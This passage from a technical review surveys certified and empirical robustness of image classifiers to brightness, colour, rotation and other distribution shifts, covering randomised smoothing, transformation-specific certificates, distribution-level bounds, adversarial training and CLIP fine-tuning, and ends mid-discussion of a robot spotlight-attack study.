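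One approach, convex relaxation, works through the network unit by unit. Many units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the graph of output against input bends at zero. Suppose the allowed changes to a picture can put one unit's input anywhere from −1 to 2. The verifier replaces the bent line with the triangle between it and the straight line joining its two ends. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything from 0 to about 0.67.

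Finding the worst result over all these triangles is much easier than finding it over all the bends. If the label stays the same in this exaggerated worst case, it stays the same under every real change. But the exaggeration builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier fails to certify many pictures that are safe. A method of this kind produced the small certified network for binarised MNIST.

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size or design because it needs only their answers. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, used the standard procedure, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019:

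1. Make 100 copies of the picture and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Note the label that the network gives most often, and call it A.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the network labels A.
3. From that count, calculate a lower limit p_A on the true share of noisy copies labelled A, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above one half, answer A and calculate the certified radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

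The radius is an ℓ2 distance:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here p_B is an upper limit on the share of the second most common label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice, researchers set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a label given to 90% of the noisy copies has a radius of 0.32, and one given to 97.7% has a radius of 0.50. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only 0.95, because a finite sample can't show that the true share is exactly 100%.

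The formula works because moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. The worst case is a network that answers A everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The share of A then falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

and no network can lose more than that. If σ is 0.25 and A starts with 97.7% of the copies, it keeps at least 84% after a move of 0.25. After a move of 0.5 it might have only 50%, and the guarantee ends.

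The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image. The network without the noise has no certificate. The theorem is exact, but p_A, the probability that the network predicts the top class under noise, is estimated by sampling, so each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Convex relaxation has no sampling error.

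### One picture, one radius

For a picture x and a smoothed classifier g, the certificate proves that

$$g(x+\delta)=g(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\mathrm{CR}$$

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same for an image x and its close neighbours. The prediction can still be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover any other images.

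Adding 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255, to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture moves it 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, in ℓ2 distance. That is over five times a certified radius of 0.5. (Pixels that are already nearly white can't rise by the full amount, which shortens the move slightly.) A radius of 0.5 covers uniform brightening of only about 2.3 steps. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, it covers only a third of one step, because the picture has 49 times as many values.

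The original certificate is still true after the brightening, but it applies to the original picture. The classifier's owner can run the procedure again on the brighter one. If the classifier now gives the wrong label, the new certificate proves that the mistake is stable. If it gives the right label, but to fewer of the noisy copies than before, the radius shrinks. The radius might also stay the same or grow, and the first certificate doesn't help predict which will happen.

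Certified accuracy has the same limitation, because it describes only one test set. If next year's pictures are darker, each new certificate will be as sound as the old ones, but the share of pictures that receive one may be quite different.

Several certificates together can cover a longer path. In the brightening example, the owner could certify the picture at four evenly spaced levels, from the original to the full 0.05. Neighbouring levels are 0.92 apart, so every brightness in between is within 0.46 of a certified picture. If all four have the same label and a radius of 0.5, the certificates prove that label for every uniform brightening from 0 to 0.05. Certificates for rotation use a version of this idea.

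### Certified radii in fog and low contrast

Sun and colleagues measured how much certificates shrink on corrupted images. They grouped the same 15 corruptions that OODRobustBench uses by the frequencies they affect most. The high-frequency group contains three kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. The mid-frequency group contains four kinds of blur and an elastic distortion, and the low-frequency group contains brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow.

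Their measure is the average certified radius, which counts a wrong answer as zero. It equals the area under a graph of certified accuracy against radius, so it falls both when the classifier makes more mistakes and when its correct answers become less secure. These are the results for networks trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, average radius | Change | ImageNet, average radius | Change |
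|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | | 0.600 | |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 | −6% | 0.385 | −36% |
| Middle-frequency corruptions | 0.353 | −23% | 0.228 | −62% |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 | −35% | 0.155 | −74% |

The radii for the two datasets aren't directly comparable, because the noise level was 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet.

The low-frequency average combines very different results. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.439 under the brightness corruption, only 5% below the original. It was 0.187 in fog and 0.137 under reduced contrast, which is 70% below the original. So a brightened picture can lie far outside the original picture's certified radius and still have a certified radius nearly as large.

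Part of the loss under reduced contrast arises because the radius is measured in absolute pixel values. The fixed attack budget in OODRobustBench had the same problem. If contrast halves, even a classifier that handled pale pictures perfectly would have about half the radius, and the added noise would be twice as strong relative to the picture.

Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to a weakness of the method rather than to pictures that are too hard. They report that other networks, chosen for their performance on corrupted pictures, remain highly accurate in all three groups. This is good evidence that the objects are still recognisable, but it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the classifier's new mistakes and how much from shrinking certified distances.

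A second test avoided changes in contrast. It added a single wave pattern with an ℓ2 length of 4 to each CIFAR-10 picture and measured the average radius for each pattern in turn. The average was always below 0.3 with coarse and medium patterns but stayed high with fine ones. This happened with three kinds of training, including one that combines smoothing with adversarial training.

Their explanation resembles the one for adversarial training. Noise swamps the fine patterns in an image but disturbs the coarse ones much less, so a network trained on noisy images learns to tolerate changes mainly in the fine patterns.

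### When colour points to the wrong class

A more extreme failure occurs in the coloured-MNIST experiment by Qiao and colleagues. The classifier must separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. In the training pictures, each group usually has its own colour, red or green. In the test pictures, the colours are reversed.

With randomised smoothing at σ = 0.25, accuracy was 21.0% and the average certified radius was 0.07. On plain MNIST, where colour is unrelated to the label, accuracy was 72.0% and the radius was 0.37. Guessing between two groups would give 50% accuracy, well above 21.0%, so the classifier must have been relying on colour, which led to wrong answers.

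Qiao's group also compared four standard ways of training a smoothed classifier at a noise level of 0.12. Accuracy on the reversed colours ranged from 12.1% to 27.2%. The least accurate classifier still had a certified accuracy of 10.3% at a radius of 0.45, close to the largest possible at this noise level, which means most of its few correct answers were very stable. These figures count wrong answers as zero, so they don't measure how stable those answers were, but a classifier that relies on colour could well be just as stable when it is wrong.

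People would read every digit correctly in both sets, but the shift is not purely meaning-preserving, because it changes the link between colour and label as well as the pictures' appearance. A camera that tints every photograph pink does not make a useful clue misleading. The experiment shows that certificates offer no protection against a false clue learned in training, but it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary tint would matter.

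### Proofs for brightness and rotation

A change of brightness is enormous in pixel distance, but it takes only one number to describe. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses this to build certificates for particular transformations. For brightness, the method repeatedly brightens or darkens the whole picture by a random amount and takes the model's most common answer, instead of adding independent noise to thousands of pixel values.

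The formula for the radius is the same, but the radius is now measured in brightness. If the random brightness shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the model predicts one label 97.7% of the time, the certificate covers any shift of up to 0.4, lighter or darker. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a shift of 0.4 is an ℓ2 distance of 22.

The proof requires two changes in a row to equal a single change of the same kind. For example, brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3. Blur and sliding also have this property, provided that the gap left by sliding a picture is filled with the picture's own reflection. Combining brightness and contrast is harder because the effect of a brightness change depends on whether the contrast changes first. Li and colleagues correct for this with an extra step that lowers the estimated share of winning answers.

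The brightness formula does not cut off pixel values above 1, although ordinary image files do. A cut-off would break the rule for combining changes, which the proof relies on. A pixel at 0.8 that brightens by 0.4 would stop at 1, and darkening it by 0.4 would then give 0.6 instead of 0.8. The proof therefore doesn't automatically extend to a photograph so overexposed that its bright areas have lost detail.

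Rotation breaks the rule too. Turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 30 degrees, because each turn has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones. For rotation, Li's group goes back to ordinary pixel noise and builds a chain of certificates:

1. Rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles within the range. One of their CIFAR-10 calculations used 556.
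2. Calculate an upper limit on how far any rotated picture in between can be, in ℓ2 distance, from the nearest of these.
3. Certify the picture at every sampled angle.
4. If the label is always the same and the smallest radius is larger than the distance from step 2, the label is proved for the whole range.

The grid search in the previous section could miss a failure between two angles. The distance limit in step 2 of the proof rules this out. The method also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so that the corners don't change abruptly during rotation. This removes about a fifth of the picture's area, and the certificate applies only to pictures masked this way.

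The results below are percentages, based on 500 test images from each dataset. "Attacked" is the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attacks designed for these transformations. "Ordinary" is an undefended network's accuracy under the same attacks.

| Allowed change | CIFAR-10: certified | Attacked | Ordinary | ImageNet: certified | Attacked | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0 | 87.4 | 42.6 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
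| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4 | 85.8 | 9.6 | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Resizing ±30% | 58.8 | 67.0 | 51.2 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, ℓ2 change of 0.05 | 55.2 | 64.0 | 0.4 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 14.0 |

The brightness certificates are very tight. Certified accuracy is less than half a percentage point below accuracy under attack, so a better attack could lower accuracy on these images by less than that. An attack alone could not establish this limit. The certificates also cover changes more than 40 times larger than an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 would cover.

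The results for rotation and resizing on ImageNet are less impressive. The undefended network is about as accurate as the smoothed classifier under the rotation attacks, and 13 points more accurate when the attacker resizes the picture. A user of the smoothed classifier gains a proof for 26.4% of the pictures but gives up accuracy that the undefended network keeps in practice. A better attack might lower the undefended network's accuracy, although there are few ways to resize a picture and an attacker can try most of them.

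The last row adds a small pixel attack to the rotation and brightening, which comes closer to the combined attacks that defeated adversarially trained networks. But the pixel attack's ℓ2 limit of 0.05 is only a tenth of the usual limit.

An earlier method, DeepG, certifies rotation without random sampling. It calculates limits on every pixel value over a range of angles and passes those limits through the network. Li and colleagues report that DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, against 70.6% for their own method. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the figures were 10.6% and 63.6%. DeepG certified none of the images for combined changes in brightness and contrast, even over a smaller range of ±30%. Its limits become too loose when the range is wide. The two kinds of certificate are not quite equivalent, though, because DeepG's proofs don't have the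 small chance of error that comes from sampling.

### A guarantee for a whole collection

A company that installs a new camera may care more about its classifier's overall accuracy than about any single picture. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on that accuracy for a classifier that recolours each picture once, at random, before labelling it.

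The bound depends on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new collections. To calculate it, pair each old picture with a new one so that the average change within the pairs is as small as possible. That average is the distance, written ε. Kumar's group measures the change in units of colour or brightness instead of pixels, and both pictures in a pair must have the same label. If h̄(x, y) is the chance that the randomised classifier gives picture x its correct label y, then

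$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\bar h(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\bar h(x,y)]\,\Big|\le\psi(\epsilon)$$

The function ψ limits how much the random versions of two pictures can differ, given the distance between the pictures. If the random versions overlap heavily, the network receives nearly the same inputs in both cases, so its accuracy can't change much.

A colour shift multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by a power of two, then rescales the picture so that its brightest value is 1. Doubling the red counts as a shift of 1. With Gaussian randomisation, ψ(ε) is erf(ε/(2√2σ)). At σ = 0.8, an average shift of 1 could lower accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, which is a very weak guarantee. At σ = 10, the limit is four points.

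The guarantee is stronger because randomisation at σ = 10 typically makes one channel hundreds of times brighter than the others. The network then receives little more than a picture in a single colour, so it can't learn to be very sensitive to the balance between colours.

Kumar and colleagues also extend this idea to shifts of any size. One version of their classifier picks a colour channel at random, rescales it and blanks the other two. Colour shifts then have no effect, so the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% however large the shift. For hue, the classifier rotates the colours by a random angle around the whole colour wheel. A picture and its hue-shifted copy then produce the same distribution of random pictures, so the certified accuracy is 87.9% for every hue shift.

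This guarantee covers an attacker who picks the worst hue for each picture, provided the attacker can't predict the random angle. It does not cover the attack that defeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, because that attack also changed the pictures' saturation. For saturation and brightness, Kumar's group has a separate bound on the loss of accuracy, min(ε/a, 1), where ε is the average shift in the images and a is the width of the range of random shifts. At a width of 12, which they used in their main comparison, an average shift of 1 could lower accuracy by up to 8.3 points.

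The guarantee covers average accuracy but not individual predictions. The same picture may get different labels depending on the random colour, but each prediction needs only one random picture instead of 100,000. Calculating the bound for the whole collection, with 99.9% confidence, took about 25 seconds.

The colour bound's main assumption is that every new picture is an exact recoloured copy of one that could have come from the old collection. If no setting of the colour formula turns one picture into the other, the distance between them is infinite. A real camera also changes the noise and sharpness, and the bound then gives no guarantee.

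Measuring in pixels removes this problem but makes the bound much weaker. With Gaussian pixel noise of 0.25, the bound allows accuracy to fall by up to 68 points for an average ℓ2 change of 0.5. Brightening every image by 0.05 produces an average ℓ2 change of about 2.8, for which the bound allows a drop of nearly 100 points.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid both random recolouring and assumptions about the kind of change. Their bound works for any classifier, including a large ImageNet network. It uses the Hellinger distance, which compares how often each picture occurs in the two collections and runs from 0 to 1. If the error rate on the old collection is e_P and the distance is at most ρ, the error rate on the new one, e_Q, satisfies

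$$e_Q\le e_P+2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\sqrt{e_P(1-e_P)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e_P)$$

as long as ρ is not too large.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5%, and 10% of its pictures now come from a new camera whose pictures never match the old ones exactly. The Hellinger distance is then about 0.23, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 27%. Simple arithmetic gives a tighter limit of 14.5%, which is the overall error rate if the classifier gets every new picture wrong. The bound is looser because it also covers every other change of the same size, such as one that makes the hardest old pictures more common.

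If all the pictures come from the new camera, the Hellinger distance reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound no longer applies. The distance is the same whether the new pictures are slightly brighter or completely unrecognisable, because it doesn't account for how much each picture has changed. The Wasserstein distance does, which makes it much better suited to a shift that alters every picture a little.

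### Changes described in words

The certificates for brightness, rotation and colour each rely on a formula for the change, but nobody has a formula for making a dog look older or a room look cosier. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) describe the change in words instead. They work with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when the caption suits the picture. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a gyoza" and picks the closest.

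To certify a change in shape, Yang's group takes the embeddings of two captions, one for a gyoza and one for a triangular gyoza. Together these define a flat plane within the much larger space of embeddings. The method rotates the part of the picture's embedding that lies in this plane towards the second caption and leaves the rest alone. If φ is the angle, the lead of one label over another is

$$m(\varphi)=A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C$$

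where A, B and C are constants for that picture and pair of labels. Solving m(φ) = 0 for every pair gives all the angles at which the answer could change, so the certificate is exact and needs no sampling.

On a scale where 0 is the original picture and 1 is the full change, one photograph of gyoza keeps its label up to 0.77 as it becomes more "triangular", and then the label changes to "samosa". The label changes to "dumplings" at 0.63 when the photograph moves towards a soft photographic style, and it never changes when the photograph moves towards "on a plate".

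These proofs cover a path through the space of embeddings, but they don't show that a real photograph of a more triangular gyoza would have an embedding on that path. The method assumes that similarity to a caption measures how strongly a picture has the property described, and that the two captions differ only in that property. The certificate also can't determine whether the correct label should change when the gyoza becomes triangular.

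Yang and colleagues allow for some mismatch between words and pictures by letting the user choose a distance δ. The certificate then covers every embedding within δ of the path. The label is certified wherever its lead over each other label is more than δ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings, so a larger δ leaves less of the path certified. Yang and colleagues did not estimate how large δ should be for real pictures, so the user has to guess.

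As a check, they fitted paths to sequences of real pictures and calculated the share of each path on which the answer stayed the same. For colour changes, this share differed from the share on the caption-based path by an average of 11.3 percentage points for cars and 21.3 points for textures. There was no difference for Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, but this can happen because the answer never changes on either path. The check is also partly circular, because a vision-language model ordered the real pictures.

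The method gives no certified accuracy comparable to the 87.0% for brightness or the 87.9% for hue. Its certificates cover a far wider variety of changes, but they start from an embedding, and the proof does not cover the step from a changed photograph to its embedding.

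## Can training or preprocessing remove the sensitivity?

When Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white and retrained the classifier, robust accuracy rose from 95.1% to 98.1%. Rounding each picture before classifying it protects a classifier much less than this result suggests. The attacks in that test started from pictures that were already black and white, whereas in use an attacker would change the picture before the rounding.

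Training works better than preprocessing. Networks can learn to withstand many of the changes they are trained on, often with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. But the protection carries over poorly to other kinds of change, and a network that has learned to ignore a change fails at tasks where that change matters.

### Rounding before or after the attack

On a picture that is already black and white, rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5. But if an attacker changes a grayscale picture before it is rounded, any pixel within ε of 0.5 can end up on either side of the threshold. Rounding then turns that small change into a jump between black and white.

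On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker flip pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. Ordinary digits have few such pixels, mostly at the edges of strokes, so rounding may still be a useful defence there. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker flip any value from 120 to 135. That is 16 of the 256 possible values, so if pixel values were evenly spread, the attacker could flip about 192 of the 3,072 values in each picture. The number would be much higher in some pictures. A stretch of grey pavement could lie entirely within this range, and the attacker could turn it into any pattern of black, white and brightly coloured dots.

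Gentler saturation has the same weakness. At level 4, it turns an eight-step change in a mid-grey pixel into a 32-step change. In the retraining test, the attacker could change the saturated pixels by only eight steps.

Rounding can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. An evaluator who relied on PGD would report high robust accuracy, but an attacker could still search for combinations of pixels whose rounded values can be changed to cause errors.

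No preprocessing step, including rounding, can make a network more robust than the best possible classifier of the original pictures, because the step and the network together are a classifier of those pictures. Trained networks fall far short of that limit, so preprocessing could still help by making a robust rule easier to learn. Rounding is a poor choice for photographs, because it lowers even ordinary networks' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 15 points.

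Preprocessing might instead undo the shift. For instance, software can stretch a pale photograph back to full contrast, so that it resembles the images the network was trained on. But if an attacker has already altered the pale photograph, stretching it also enlarges the attacker's changes, so the attacker keeps the advantage that low contrast gave.

### Training on random changes

Researchers can also train the network on the changes it is likely to encounter, instead of preprocessing the images. Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang did this on ImageNet in *Beyond Lp Norms*, using 24 physical changes, including rotation, blur, noise, brightness, snow and fog.

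They used each change as an attack, trying 50 random settings on every picture and keeping the most damaging one. Gradient searches had little success because the loss has many separate peaks, as Engstrom's group had found with rotations. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 68.4% accuracy on clean images and averaged 21.4% under the 24 attacks.

Adversarial training against such an attack normally means generating several altered copies of each picture and training on the one the model classifies worst. Sehwag and colleagues instead altered each picture once, at random, and trained on the result. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, this worked about as well as training on the worst of ten copies and took a sixth of the computation.

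Training one network on all 24 changes, with one picked at random for each picture at each step, raised average accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 50.0% and clean accuracy to 71.8%. The table shows the gains on ImageNet, in percentage points of accuracy under attack.

| Kind of change | Trained on the same change only | Trained on all 24 changes | Trained on another change of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
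| Geometric (8 changes) | 27.8 | 21.0 | 10 |
| Noise (6) | 37.3 | 38.1 | 6 |
| Blur (5) | 26.7 | 28.2 | 8 |
| Brightness and contrast (2) | 26.8 | 22.1 | 20 |
| Weather (3) | 37.7 | 32.9 | 9 |

A network trained on all 24 changes does almost as well against each kind as a network trained for one change alone, with a gap of at most seven points. Training on one change also gives some protection against others of the same kind, but on average it slightly reduces protection against other kinds. Training on geometric changes, noise, blur or weather made networks two to six points less accurate under attacks on brightness and contrast.

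These gains are probably larger than most users would see, because the ordinary network was trained without any random alterations, whereas standard ImageNet training includes random crops and flips. The 50.0% is an average over separate attacks, so an attacker who could choose among all 24 changes for each picture would do more damage. The 24 changes also don't include hue shifts.

Training on random physical changes gave no protection against pixel attacks. On the ten-class images, a network trained on all 24 changes had 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255. When Sehwag and colleagues added ℓ∞ attacks to the training mix, accuracy under those attacks rose to 64%, while robustness to the physical changes fell by only 1% to 5%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how accurate the network would be on a rotated or foggy image that an attacker had then altered pixel by pixel.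 In Rowe's CIFAR-10 experiments, such combinations were much harder to withstand than either attack alone.

### Training against several attacks

Researchers have also tried training against several kinds of attack, hoping the network will also withstand others. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. The types included three norm-limited attacks, recolouring, two kinds of warping and changes to JPEG compression.

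Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a specialist, a ResNet-18 that trained against the attack in question and nothing else. For a model h and an attack P, the score is

$$100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

where acc\* is the specialist's accuracy. A model with 45% accuracy under an attack that leaves the specialist with 60% would score 75.

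The best average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76. The best worst-case score, which counts only the attack on which a model does worst relative to the specialist, was 3.30. So for every model, at least one attack cut accuracy to 3.3% or less, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

No model had been trained against all nine types of attack, and the worst-case score depends on how strong the strongest settings are. But attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to withstand. On elastic attacks, which warp the picture like a rubber sheet, the best model had an average score of only 38.48.

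A model trained against three norms with extra data had the highest average score. A model trained against a single ℓ2 attack with a million additional synthetic images came second, scoring 65.44, compared with 63.54 for a model trained against all three norms without extra data. These models differ in other ways too, but adding images seems to help the average about as much as adding attacks.

When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to one kind of training, the average score reached 69.14 but the worst-case score hardly changed. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic attacks. Larger networks generally did worse on both measures, though they often do better against a single known attack.

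Those experiments used perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021. It replaces the limit on pixel changes with a limit on LPIPS, an automatic estimate of how different two images look to a person. The attacker may recolour an image, warp it or add noise, as long as the estimated difference stays small. This single broad limit is meant to prepare a network for unforeseen attacks.

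Networks trained in this way took the top two places on the leaderboard for worst-case performance, but scored only 3.30 and 3.04. Their clean accuracy was about 72%, among the lowest of the 16 models. The method protects against changes that are hard to see, but a brightened or recoloured photograph can look obviously different and still show the same object. It also relies on LPIPS, which the SCOOTER study found to be an unreliable guide to what people notice.

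The benchmark excludes classifiers that round their input, because it accepts only models with non-zero gradients. Most of its attacks follow gradients, so the results could be misleading for models whose gradients are zero.

### Combined changes and learned changes

Real pictures often change in several ways at once. Hsiung and colleagues (2023) extended adversarial training to attacks that combine pixel changes with changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. A new camera alters the whole picture, so this kind of training comes closer to what the camera's owner needs. Dai and colleagues consider recolouring or rotating a whole picture a weaker test than attacks that adjust pixels separately, which is a fair objection if the aim is to find the strongest attacker.

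Training on combinations can help, as Rowe's experiment with rotation followed by PGD showed, but the network still misclassified most of the attacked images.

Training on a hue shift or a rotation is easy because a short formula describes it. Snow on a road sign has no such formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Alexander Robey's doctoral thesis, therefore uses learned "models of natural variation". A second network, G, learns from examples how pictures vary, such as from clear weather to snow, and a setting δ controls the variation. The classifier then trains on

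$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the usual adversarial training problem with G(x, δ) in place of x + δ. The attacker now chooses the worst kind of snow, within a range Δ, instead of the worst pixel changes. Robey also tests whether a model learned from one dataset can be useful on others, which would avoid the need to collect new examples each time.

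The classifier can learn only from the variation that G produces. If G adds only light snow, training will not prepare the classifier for a blizzard. If G blurs the number on a speed-limit sign while adding snow, the classifier trains on an image that a person might no longer label the same way.

### New shapes and new colours

Zimmerli and colleagues examined more closely which changes a network can handle after training on similar changes. They overlaid ImageNet photographs with semi-transparent grids of nested polygons, like those in some CAPTCHAs. They then continued training three ResNet-50 networks on a set of photographs, half of which had a pattern overlaid.

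People can still recognize most pictures despite the patterns. Six people choosing from ten classes correctly identified 93.3% of the pictures with the densest pattern in the human test. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 26.2%, and one of the retrained networks identified 87.2%, although its training had used a different, fainter pattern.

The retrained networks were also robust to other new shapes. The ordinary network lost 38.7% of its correct answers with five-sided polygons and 46.8% with 20-sided ones, while all three retrained networks lost less than 16% in both cases. They were also robust to rotated grids and to more or fewer polygons.

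A network trained on one colour scheme did worse on two others. Training on two schemes helped, but all three networks had trouble with a third scheme that none had seen. The network trained on the widest mixture of patterns and colours did best when both the patterns and the colours were new.

Zimmerli and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning, but it is closer to random augmentation because they did not choose the patterns to fool the network being trained. The result agrees with Sehwag's finding that training on some changes protects mainly against others of the same kind. It also suggests that these kinds can be narrow, since a pattern's colour mattered more than its shape.

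Another possible approach is to use a larger model or more training data, in the hope that the model has already seen enough variation. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models without adversarial training, using masks, random colour changes, weather, noise and artistic versions of objects. On average, the share of correct answers lost was 13.4 percentage points smaller for a model with ten times as many parameters. Ten times as much training data was associated with an improvement of only 3.2 points. Larger models usually train on more data, and when the researchers separated the two effects, the improvement from ten times the data shrank to about half a point.

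If errors kept falling at the rate found for carefully collected datasets, eliminating them would take about 263 trillion images. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it shows how slowly extra data helps.

Mild colour changes are the exception, because the best models already handle them well. After a random hue shift, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 14.6% of its correct answers, while DINOv2-G, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, lost 2.1%. For random brightness changes, the losses were 10.0% and 3.8%. These tests applied one random change to each picture, with no pixel attack, so they are not evidence that DINOv2-G would resist PGD or an attacker who searched for the worst hue.

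### Fine-tuning CLIP against attacks

Much of the work in 2026 starts from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP can classify pictures from datasets it was not trained on, but pixel attacks easily make it misclassify them. Researchers therefore continue training its image encoder on attacked pictures and test whether the robustness carries over to other datasets.

Most of these tests do not involve meaning-preserving shifts. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 main datasets, including pet breeds, aircraft, textures and satellite photographs. These are new tasks with new labels, so a drop in robust accuracy between ImageNet and a set of aircraft photographs may simply mean that aircraft are harder to tell apart.

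Xing and colleagues also tested on four datasets that keep ImageNet's labels. ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. These two come closest to a change that preserves meaning, because a drawing of a lion still shows a lion. But their images aren't altered copies of ImageNet photographs, so some may be harder for reasons unrelated to style. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are less suitable for testing such changes. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes the photographs in ImageNet-A as naturally hard examples with unusual viewpoints, backgrounds or appearances.

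The table compares two versions of CLIP under a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. PMG-AFT was fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet photographs, and AdvFLYP on a million captioned pictures from the web. All figures are percentages.

| Test pictures | Original CLIP, attacked | PMG-AFT, clean | PMG-AFT, attacked | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.1 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 52.4 | 31.2 |
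| ImageNet-R | 6.3 | 59.9 | 41.0 | 60.4 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.1 | 36.9 | 25.1 | 37.1 | 25.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 | 12.3 | 3.0 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| ObjectNet | 0.1 | 21.5 | 9.6 | 22.4 | 10.7 |

PMG-AFT is eight points ahead under attack on ImageNet, which it was trained on, but slightly behind on the other four datasets. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet is also higher than the original CLIP's (61.7% against 59.8%), which Xing and colleagues take as a sign that it has partly memorised that dataset.

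Under attack, PMG-AFT keeps 64% of its correct answers on ImageNet and 68% on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Its robust accuracy is lower on drawings only because it recognises fewer of them before the attack. On the hard photographs in ImageNet-A, it keeps just 24%. A change of style therefore seems to harm robustness less than a hard photograph does, at least at this small attack budget.

At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, little robustness remains. AdvFLYP's average accuracy over the 14 main datasets falls to about 6% under three kinds of attack. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that its method averages 8.65% over 15 datasets at the same budget, under a 100-step PGD attack.

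Some published gains may also depend on testing with a weak attack. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TGA-ZSR averaged 37.9% under PGD at 1/255, ahead of every other method except the full version of AdvFLYP. It fell to 0.07% under AutoAttack.

That result is a reason to be cautious about the much higher scores in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Their method leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, adds small networks that adjust the inputs to both encoders for each picture, and combines the predictions for 32 random variations of that picture. It reached 58.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255, compared with 21.4% for their version of PMG-AFT. The main comparison used ten-step PGD, which can easily miss the best attack on a system with this many components. The other datasets in that comparison are again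 new tasks, so it doesn't show how the method handles recoloured or redrawn objects.

### When the change matters

All these methods teach a network to ignore something, which is harmful if a later task depends on it.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found this problem in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In simulation, they searched for the spotlight that would disrupt the robot most, varying the light's colour, brightness, height and width. On one set of tasks, the success rate of the SmolVLA model fell from 89.4% to zero.

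They then trained the model on images with randomly changed hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The model now succeeded 93.2% of the time under the worst spotlight they could find, and this looked like a complete solution.

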